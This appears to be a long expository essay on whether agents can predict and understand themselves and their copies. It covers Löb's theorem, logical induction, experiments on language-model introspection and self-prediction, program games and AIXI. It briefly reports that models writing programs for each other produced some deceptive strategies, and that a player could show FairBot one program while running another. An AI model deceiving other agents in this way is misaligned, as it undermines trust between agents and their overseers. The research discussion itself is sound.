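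*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an obstacle for an agent that builds or becomes another agent. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to leave tomorrow's decisions to a copy that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent knows that the copy will act only if it has a proof of safety, but to approve the arrangement, it has to conclude that the copy's actions will be safe. For each possible action, it therefore needs to prove "if the axioms prove this action safe, it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe.

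If an agent could prove in advance that whatever its copy proves is true, it could prove that if the copy proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove 0 = 1, so its axioms would be inconsistent. The agent can still check each of the copy's proofs once they exist, but then it gains little from letting the copy make the decisions.

An agent with stronger axioms can trust a copy with weaker ones. If it assumes that everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true, it can approve a successor that reasons in PA. But that successor can then approve only a still weaker successor of its own. An agent that starts with ten such layers of assumptions runs out after ten handovers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue the series indefinitely, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

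FairBot needs far less trust than this. Its code makes □P → P true for one particular P, the statement that both players cooperate, because a proof of P would cause both to cooperate. By contrast, a proof that a bridge is safe has no effect on whether it is safe.

An agent that reasons from its own code can go wrong in a similar way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let P be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. This reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves □P → P and therefore, by Löb's theorem,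 P. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Everything it has proved about itself is correct, but the proof doesn't show what it would have got by taking the $10.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that improves itself by reasoning about its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its complete initial code, what is known about its environment, and its goal. It looks for a proof that some change to the code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. As soon as it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may affect any part of the code, including the searcher.

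The machine needs only a proof that switching to its new version now has a higher expected payoff than not switching, so it can switch without predicting everything the new version will do.

Schmidhuber accepted that Gödel's theorem restricts such a machine. Any consistent system of this kind has some true statements it can't prove, so the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove even with unlimited time. The Löbian obstacle can restrict it further when a change would let a new version with the same axioms make later changes. To prove that such a change is beneficial, the machine may have to show that proofs nobody has found yet are sound.

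### Learning to predict one's own beliefs

An agent that uses probabilities can avoid some of these problems. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output. The procedure revises these probabilities at each time step as a theorem prover supplies new results.

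"Logical Induction" treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. At a price of 60 cents, a buyer gains 40 cents if the statement is true and loses 60 cents if it is false. The traders are strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The procedure for setting prices simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches each day for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, just as Kakutani's theorem guarantees that reflective oracles exist. Approximate prices are good enough here, so a program can find them.

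The procedure is itself a program, so it can have beliefs about the probabilities it sets as prices. If it systematically misjudged them, a trader could profit from the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the procedure learns to estimate its own current probabilities to any fixed accuracy, for any series of statements that a fast program can generate.

A contrarian can still write a statement that contradicts the forecast. Suppose each day's statement is "today's probability for this statement is below 0.7". If the price stayed at 0.6, the statement would be true every day, and traders would gain 40 cents a share by buying it. If the price stayed at 0.8, the statement would be false every day, and they would gain 80 cents a share by selling it. The price therefore converges to 0.7. On any given day it may be slightly above or below 0.7, and this difference decides whether the statement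 is true. But no trader can buy only when the price is just under 0.7, because a trader's purchases have to vary smoothly with the price. The share of days on which the statement is true can only settle at 70%, because otherwise a trader could profit by always buying or always selling.

A reflective oracle deals with a contrarian by randomising. A logical inductor uses no randomness, but its exact price is so hard to exploit that the statement's truth looks random. It has learned to give a probability that a fast trader can't improve on, but not to predict each day's answer.

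The procedure also learns to trust its later probabilities. Conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 0.9, it learns to give the statement a probability of roughly 0.9 or more now. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because the procedure expects its later beliefs to be reliable on average but doesn't prove that they are true.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. They don't establish how accurate the probabilities will be on any particular day, and the procedure is far too slow to use. The guarantees apply to an exact copy with the same inputs, since its prices are the same. A copy that has received different inputs is just another computation, and the procedure learns only those patterns in the copy's output that a fast trader could exploit.

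Probabilities also make FairBot's kind of cooperation harder to achieve. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* says that moving from proofs to logical inductors and reflective oracles partly overcame the Löbian obstacle but lost the cooperation that Löb's theorem had made possible. It informally proposes an agent called NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it predicts its opponent will. With a margin of 5 percentage points, two NicerBots that each predicted the other would cooperate 60% of the time would both cooperate 65% of the time. Their forecasts would be too low, and both can be correct only if they forecast 100%.

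### How much the players need to know

All results about program games assume that each player sees the program its opponent really runs. Bárász and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. If an opponent displayed FairBot's code but ran a program that always defects, FairBot would prove a true statement about the wrong program, cooperate, and earn nothing. Copies with different histories also need access to each other's memories.

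FairBots can cooperate even when they use different proof systems, but every player has to look for a proof of the right statement. That is harder to arrange when there are several good outcomes. For example, if two players could each gain by meeting at either of two places, programs like FairBot would still have to agree on which place to look for a proof about.

Cooper and colleagues say that when the program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. They prefer simulation partly because it only requires running the network. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests program games as a natural model for AI agents that transact with each other and can disclose their code. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues don't need access to code.

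In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld also asked which real programs anyone could prove things about. Both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons for their beliefs about each other. Filan said he didn't know whether something like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

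## Experiments on language models predicting themselves and their copies

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on billions of fixed numbers called weights, which its developer sets through training. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights but each with its own conversation history. Because language models are ordinary programs, researchers can check a model's predictions about itself against what it then does, which nobody can do with AIXI.

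Such tests measure approximate prediction on tasks that researchers choose. They can't show that a model predicts itself exactly or on every input, because they cover only a finite number of questions and a programmer could always wrap the model in a program that takes its forecast and outputs the opposite. A high score is therefore consistent with the impossibility proofs, and a low score doesn't confirm them, because a model may fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of practice.

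### A model against an outsider with the same evidence

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test that many later studies have adapted. Suppose a model completes the sentence "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second letter of its answer to that prompt would be. The correct prediction is "u". They ask for a property of the answer because the model could give the answer itself just by completing the sentence again. The model must reply without first writing out any reasoning.

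Before training, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, adjusting its weights with about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. The training prompts included Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, and the test used other kinds, such as lists of animals. If the examples were a model's only source of knowledge about itself, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself.

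| Model and task | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whether "Are you sure?" changes its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

In the first two rows, each model predicts itself better than the other does, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data didn't remove the advantage either, since Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than its outside predictor did.

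The researchers then changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples contained no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the predictions depend partly on whatever currently produces the answers, and not only on memorised facts about how the model used to behave.

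Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves by working out the answer internally and then extracting the letter. Naming a mountain doesn't require the model to predict itself, so this needn't start an endless regress. A regress would arise only if the hypothetical prompt also asked for a self-prediction.

Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of longer answers. Most did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked for the name of a story's main character, the length of an answer or the verdict of a film review. A model runs through its network once for each token, so it might work out a one-word answer within a single run. A 500-word story takes hundreds of runs, each of which depends on the words already chosen. The instance that writes the story therefore does hundreds of times as much computation as the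 one that must name the main character immediately. If the second instance could write the story first, it would be carrying out its copy's computation instead of predicting the result.

Length can't be the only obstacle, though, because the models also had no advantage on the "Are you sure?" questions. Training GPT-4o to predict itself didn't teach it to coordinate with itself either. On a test of whether instances can settle on the same answer without communicating, its score rose from −0.05 to 0, which Binder and colleagues still consider low.

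### The ceiling set by sampling

A model's answer also depends on how the software picks a token from the probabilities. At a setting called temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to the model's probabilities, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. When the choice is random, even a predictor that knows the exact probabilities will sometimes be wrong.

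Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that names an animal, answering "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Someone who knows these probabilities exactly can do no better than always predict "a", which is right 70% of the time.

Running a copy of the model once and reporting its answer is less accurate. The copy and the original both produce "a" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both produce "e" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree only 58% of the time. Running the copy a hundred times and reporting the most common letter would almost always bring the accuracy back to 70%. A predictor with a perfect copy of the model can therefore score lower than one that knows only how often the model produces each letter.

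The ceiling applies to guesses about a single answer, not to probability forecasts. If a model answers "a" 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% would be exactly right. Researchers can check such forecasts by sampling many answers, and Binder and colleagues took 20 samples per prompt. On a task about animal names, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after Llama was trained on its own behaviour. After training on another model's behaviour, the gap was 21.3 points. The improvement from self-training is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely answers, not their probabilities.

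The accuracies in the table come from answers at temperature 0, where perfect prediction would score 100%. The models' many mistakes were therefore failures of prediction rather than effects of random sampling.

### Privileged access or similarity

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a 2026 paper on whether models can control their internal states, gives hunger as an example. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to infer it. If a model predicts itself better than an outsider does, it may have this kind of access, or the outsider may do worse only because it differs from the model.

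Suppose model A gives the same answers as its sibling B to 95% of questions, and the same answers as an unrelated model C to 60%. Each model uses its own answer as its prediction of A's. At temperature 0, A is right every time, B 95% of the time and C 60%. B is a different model and still predicts A nearly as well as A does, so A's lead over C doesn't show that A has special knowledge of itself.

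Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. None of the models had been trained to predict itself. The researchers measured each model's grammatical preferences both by comparing the probabilities it gave to two nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and by asking it which sentence was better.

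If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical sibling. Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities only weakly, with correlations no higher than 0.25, and matched those of siblings from different random starts about as well. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even for nonsense text, where no correct answer could make the models agree.

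Song and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues' earlier one, because Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. But it weakens the earlier interpretation, because they never compared a trained model with a nearly identical one. Song and colleagues allow that larger commercial models might do better.

The distinction matters less for predicting a copy than for trusting a model's reports about itself. If the advantage comes from similarity, an exact copy has all of it, because it has the same weights. Model A in the example would predict its copy's answers as well as its own. Privileged access to a passing internal state might not help predict the copy, because a copy in a different conversation would be in a different state.

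A second team including Song tested this kind of access by asking models about their temperature setting. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had proposed a looser definition of introspection that requires only that an accurate report be caused by the state it describes. By that definition, a patient who reports a fever after reading a thermometer would be introspecting. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that the process producing the report must also be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

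In one experiment, two GPT and two Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models did no better than chance, and no better at judging themselves than each other.

Temperature is a difficult test of self-knowledge because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can only infer the temperature, for example from words in its earlier output to which it had assigned low probability. The result shows that a plausible self-report can come from general knowledge about language models, but it provides little evidence about self-reports of states that the network does represent.

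### Models trained to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models could learn to describe such states. They kept one model fixed as the target and fine-tuned others, including a copy of the target, to explain it. The copy's weights changed during training, so strictly speaking it was a modified copy explaining the original. Each explainer learned one of three tasks:

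- Describing what a pattern of activity in the target represents, such as city names. The explainer received the pattern itself as input.
- Predicting the effect of changing the target's activity. For example, the researchers replaced part of its activity on "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and asked whether its answer would change and to what.
- Predicting whether and how the target's answer to an exam question would change if the researchers removed a planted hint.

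| Task and target | Explainer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing activity in Llama-3.1-8B | Copy of the target | 76.2 |
| | Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 |
| Changing activity in Qwen3-8B | Copy of the target | 64.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 |
| Removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's question | Copy of the target | 83.4 |
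| | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 |

Qwen3-8B needed training to do well on these tasks. Without it, the model scored 5.0 on the second task and 8.9 on the third. It predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions with hints, although the researchers had arranged for the hint to cause one in about half.

Li and colleagues see evidence of privileged access in all three tasks. But in the first task, close relatives of the target did as well as the copy. On another measure, which tested descriptions of the target's complete activity at one point in a text, the earlier Llama again nearly matched the copy (49.3 against 49.7), while Qwen scored 21.1. The researchers link success to how closely the explainer's internal activity resembles the target's. A larger Llama model improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when they first trained a component to translate the target's activity into the larger model's format. The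 table includes no close relatives for the other two tasks, so the gaps there could come from privileged access, similarity or both.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage with a similar pair of models. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other. Both kinds of training helped, but the model trained on claims about the other did as well as the one trained on claims about itself. Many of the prompts came from real conversations, where replies tend to be long. This may matter if models predict themselves by simulating short answers.

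*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by testing whether a model's explanation of its behaviour helps another model predict what the first model will do next. Models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this benefit may come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the benefit also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning. The other explainers all came from different families than the model being explained, so the advantage could come from similarity rather than privileged access. The results still suggest a model can give a useful explanation of its behaviour even if it can't forecast every answer.

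*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It also describes experiments in which models chose an answer because of its position in a list and then gave unrelated reasons for the choice. Similarly, in experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in the 1970s, participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

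### Concepts that only the model can detect

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of similar models by changing a model's internal state in a way that its text didn't reveal. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and so could alter their activity directly. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Record the model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activity on the same prompt with other words. The difference represents the concept of dust.
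2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the "dust" pattern to the model's activity while it answers. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, identifies the concept correctly, and gives a coherent answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Sometimes it said it detected nothing, but its answer still showed the concept's influence, as when it added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often made its answers incoherent.

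One alternative explanation is that injections make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the normal answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Another is that the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it mention the word. When Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

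The model does much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. The results don't establish how the model detects concepts, and Lindsey warns that the model may have invented much of what it added about its experience.

The experiment shows that a model's report can depend on an internal state not yet apparent in its text, but not that the model could predict its own behaviour or a copy's. A second instance without the injection would have no "dust" pattern to detect, so it would have no advantage over any other outside observer.

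Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best overall. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the weaker GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself. If self-knowledge grows with capability, failures by models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about later models.

### Games against a supposed copy

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) studied whether models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. In their public goods game, two players each receive 10 points a round for 20 rounds and may put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players divide it equally.

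Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player if the other's contribution is fixed, so a selfish player should give nothing. The return rises to 1.6 points if the other player is certain to match the contribution. Two players who always give everything each earn 16 points a round, compared with 10 if both give nothing. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player who reasons like the agents of Meulemans and colleagues and expects its copy to match it should therefore contribute everything.

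In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, so no model faced a copy of itself. The researchers told each model either that its partner was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was the same model. They told some players to prioritise the common good and others to maximise their own points, and gave the rest only the rules. For the second study, they rephrased the instructions and stopped asking players for reasons before each move and reminding them every round who their partner was.

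The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told that it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instructions:

| Model | Study 1, common good | Study 1, own points | Study 2, common good | Study 2, own points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
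| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In Study 1, selfish players contributed more, as expected from the twin argument, but players who were supposed to care about the common good contributed less. One sentence in the paper reports that contributions fell in both cases, but its table and conclusions show that they rose for the selfish players. In Study 2, most of the differences shrank or reversed, so the effect depended heavily on wording and procedure.

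The third study used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the same instructions. The researchers again varied only what they told the players. Seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. When told that it was playing itself, Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the common good, gave up to about 2.5 points more per round, while Llama 4, instructed to be selfish, gave less in the later rounds. None of the differences for GPT-4o was significant.

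So telling a model that its partner is a copy can change its behaviour, whether or not the statement is true. But Long and Teplica didn't ask the models to forecast their partners' contributions, so the games don't measure how well the models understood their copies. The experiments also compared a model's own name only with the phrase "another AI agent", so some of the effect may come from naming any model. A third condition naming a different model could have tested this.

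*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) proposes that a model gives behavioural evidence of self-awareness when it adjusts to opponents described as "like you". Long and Teplica's first study shows a problem with this test, because their models adjusted to a false description. An adjustment may show that a model has expectations about agents like itself, but not that those expectations are accurate.

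### Models that write programs for each other to read

Language models can also play program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict and classify the strategies in players' programs. They also had models write programs and revise them over repeated games. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative, some were deceptive, and some simply maximised the player's own payoff.

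These games make prediction easier by replacing a network of billions of weights with a short program. A model that reads the program correctly can predict its moves without understanding the model that wrote it, but may still fail to predict the next program that model will write.

Copies of a model don't necessarily write identical programs, so they can't rely on Tennenholtz's method of comparing texts. Suppose two instances get the same instructions and each writes a 200-token program. If they have a 99% chance of choosing the same next token as long as their texts have matched so far, their programs will be identical only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At temperature 0 the programs should match. Otherwise, the instances need a method more like FairBot's.

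## What incomputability does and does not show about understanding a mind

Bensinger's claim that two AIXIs could never fully understand each other moves from a fact about computability to a conclusion about understanding. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AIXI gives positive probability only to worlds that a program could generate.
2. No program can generate a world that contains an AIXI.
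3. An agent can fully understand another only if it gives positive probability to an exact description of it.
4. Therefore, two AIXIs can never fully understand each other.

The first premise follows from Hutter's definition. Leike and Hutter's proof supports the second, as long as the other AIXI has no fixed lifetime and may face any history. Bensinger doesn't state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

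The third premise is true by definition if "fully understand" means assigning positive probability to an exact description, but then the conclusion only restates that AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis class. If understanding means learned prediction or a working explanation, the premise is false, because neither requires an exact description. The conclusion also doesn't extend to ideal reasoners in general, since reflective AIXI considers worlds that contain other agents like itself.

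### Replies from AIXI's defenders

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's essays. One accepted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but thought the same was true of people and probably of every agent, though the specialist admitted having no proof. The specialist thought that an agent needs to know how its observations and rewards depend on its actions, and that AIXI learns this. If a fault makes the left-arm command move the right arm from step 718 on, AIXI will still believe that it gave the left-arm command. But it will see the right arm move and can learn the new connection, because the faulty robot is also a computable environment.

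Xia similarly objects in *The Problem with AIXI* that people also have trouble predicting the results of changes to themselves that they have never tried. Rob B thinks people can learn about themselves from others. Someone who wonders what a hallucinogen would do to them can study its effects on other people, or on mice, and expect something similar. AIXI can study the same cases, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of the creatures affected. So even if every agent has limited self-knowledge, people have an advantage over AIXI because they can consider that someone else might have a mind like their own.

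Other commenters argued that an approximate self-model is enough. One proposed giving two AIXI robots cameras and a smiley face that lights up whenever they get a reward, then letting each move about in front of a mirror before putting them in a room together. Each could then notice that the other robot moves and lights up just as its own reflection did. Someone replied, correctly, that an exact duplicate still wouldn't fit into AIXI's hypothesis class, but the robots only need a rough likeness to recognise each other. A commenter who had discussed the problem with Hutter said he held a similar view, that AIXI would form a model of its body by watching itself through its camera. The model might leave out only the part that produces and stores its actions.

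Another commenter argued that AIXI could learn that its world contains an agent arbitrarily close to AIXI, but not that the match is exact. Some programs simulate a robot whose actions match AIXI's to any desired accuracy, and AIXI gives more weight to those that fit its observations. A critic objected that the simulated robot must become more accurate as observations accumulate, so its program must get longer, and perhaps no such program ever becomes the leading hypothesis. AIXI might then keep replacing one approximate model of its twin with a longer one, and how well it predicts the twin would depend on how quickly these programs grow.

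### Approximating something incomputable

The programs needed to print more and more entries of an incomputable list may grow very slowly. One such list goes through all programs in order, with a 1 for each program that eventually stops and a 0 for each that runs forever. No program can print this whole list, because such a program would solve the halting problem. But a short program can print the first n entries if it contains n and the number k of the first n programs that eventually stop. It runs the first n programs in parallel until k of them have stopped, then writes 1 for those and 0 for the rest.

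For the first 2^20 entries, about a million, each of the two numbers takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 500 bits, the whole program takes about 540, so Solomonoff's mixture makes at most about 540 wrong guesses in a million. For the first 2^30 entries, about a billion, the program is 20 bits longer, so the limit rises to about 560. No program in the mixture is right about the whole list, but the mixture's mistakes become extremely rare.

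Nobody has shown that a second AIXI's moves are this regular. If each move is a choice between two options, and the shortest program that reproduces the moves grows by one bit per move, the bound allows for AIXI only guessing. Incomputability alone doesn't determine whether the moves are closer to the regular case or to this one. As one commenter pointed out, AIXI can also treat whatever it can't work out as chance, because its mixture covers worlds with random elements. It might settle on a model in which its twin cooperates 95% of the time.

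A low error rate isn't always enough, though, because the bound doesn't show which entries the mixture gets wrong. An agent facing a single irreversible decision may need one of those entries to be right.

### Seeing oneself as part of the world

Bensinger could accept all this and still object, because his complaint concerns AIXI's picture of itself as well as its precision. For example, an AIXI controlling Wyeth's clean-up robot can never learn that radiation changes how it chooses. This is also why Bensinger thinks an AIXI couldn't reason directly from its twin's computations to its own. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about. AIXI is a good model of Alexei but not of Emmy.

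Perfect prediction wouldn't remove this defect. *AIXI and Existential Despair* points out that two models that predict equally well can lead AIXI to very different actions. Suppose a robot's chip runs a computable approximation of AIXI. One model of the world takes the agent's chosen action as input and moves the robot's arm accordingly. Another ignores the input and simulates the physics of the chip to work out what the arm will do. Both models predict the same observations as long as the chip works. But the agent's action can affect its reward only in the first model, so an agent that relies on the second has no reason to prefer one action over another.

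Bensinger is therefore right that a more accurate model isn't always enough. But the robot in this example is computable, so the problem doesn't come from incomputability. Self-AIXI and similar agents address the problem more directly by predicting their own actions.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees AIXI's separation from its world as part of a broader mistake that he calls computational dualism. Descartes thought the mind was a separate substance that acts on the body, and Bennett thinks AI researchers treat software's relation to hardware in much the same way. Software's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it, so he argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective.

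Bennett relies on a result proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Changing the universal machine changes the number of errors in Solomonoff induction by at most a constant, but AIXI has no similar guarantee, because it may never explore enough to correct a bad starting bias. Suppose that staying in a room gives a reward of 0.1 per round, and opening the door would give 1 per round forever. If AIXI's universal machine gives 99% of the weight to worlds where opening the door gives no reward ever again, AIXI values opening it at only 0.01 per round, so it stays in the room and never discovers its mistake.

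Bennett instead describes a mind as part of its environment, in terms of inputs and outputs. Among the policies that solve a task, he recommends the one that rules out the fewest possibilities, whereas AIXI favours short programs. He restates this approach in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) and acknowledges that using it to optimise hardware would mean searching an infinite space of possible bodies.

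Bennett's objection would apply equally to a computable AIXI, so it doesn't support the inference from incomputability to misunderstanding. The objection does matter when two AIXIs use different universal machines, since knowing that the other agent is an AIXI may then reveal little about how it will act. Exact copies use the same machine, so they avoid this problem. Bennett's alternative also depends on a choice, because it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. His results concern how well a policy carries over to new tasks, and he doesn't apply them to agents that model each other.

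### Undecidable questions and particular programs

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any program always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. For any program p, we could write a new program that runs p and then cooperates. The new program always cooperates if p stops, and never makes a move if p runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether p stops, but no program can do that for every p.

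If a program consists of the single instruction "cooperate", anyone who reads it can see that it always cooperates. Rice's theorem rules out a prediction method that works for all programs, but it doesn't make any particular program unpredictable.

A particular program can still be very hard to understand. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlesworth (2014), describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it never stops. The difficulty came from the mathematics behind this program, and no one could have used Rice's theorem to predict how long the proof would take.

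In the preprint *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims that autonomy implies undecidability. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal state doesn't depend only on its immediate input, it generates some actions from its own internal logic, and it can read from and write to its environment. Azadi argues that such an agent could use its environment as the tape of a universal Turing machine. One could then prepare the agent and its environment to run any program, and no algorithm could tell, for every starting state, whether the agent would ever reach the state that represents stopping.

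Because the proof varies the starting state, it concerns an infinite family of questions. It doesn't show that a particular agent's next action is unpredictable, since an observer who knows the agent's program and current state could run the program for one more step.

The step from autonomy to universal computation is also doubtful. A heating controller with a timer records how long it has been running, switches off according to its own rules, and both measures and changes the temperature of the room. It meets Azadi's three conditions but can't run arbitrary programs. Azadi's theorem also requires that the agent be able to achieve arbitrary goals, and much of what Azadi attributes to autonomy seems to follow from this requirement instead. Azadi also acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources.

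### Worst cases and typical cases

The diagonal argument proves that for every computable predictor, there is a sequence it fails to predict. How often a predictor fails also depends on which sequences it is likely to be given, which the argument doesn't cover. Many practical cases are manageable, even though the halting problem is undecidable. Charlesworth cites software that proves that certain operating-system programs will stop, and other software that proves that certain programs will run forever.

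Foster and Young's theorem, by contrast, covers typical cases, because it holds for almost all payoffs in games like matching pennies. But the failure it describes comes from the players' incentives, and unlimited computing power wouldn't prevent it.

### Explaining without predicting

Someone can also explain a process without being able to predict where it will lead. Azadi's example of a process with no shortcut is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and produces a new row at every step. If the current values of a cell and its two neighbours, read from left to right, are 000, 100 or 111, the cell becomes 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. With a suitable starting row, this rule can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable.

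Anyone who knows a cellular automaton's rule can fully explain a cell's value by tracing it back through earlier rows. But predicting the millionth row may require computing every row before it.

Explanations of people's behaviour usually refer to their goals and beliefs. Someone who knows that a buyer wants a house but can't borrow more than a certain sum may be unable to predict the buyer's next offer, but can explain why the bidding stopped where it did. Such an explanation must still rule out some offers, because one that would have fitted any offer explains very little.

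Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. An AIXI agent can predict every move its twin makes and still be wrong about why the twin makes it, because the agent mistakes the twin for a world that repeats the agent's own actions.

### Gödel's theorem and human understanding

Xia's defence of AIXI assumes that human brains are computable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books from 1989 onwards, used Gödel's theorem to argue that human understanding isn't. Their argument goes roughly like this:

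1. Suppose some program F produces exactly the mathematical statements that a certain person can establish.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true statement G that F never produces.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
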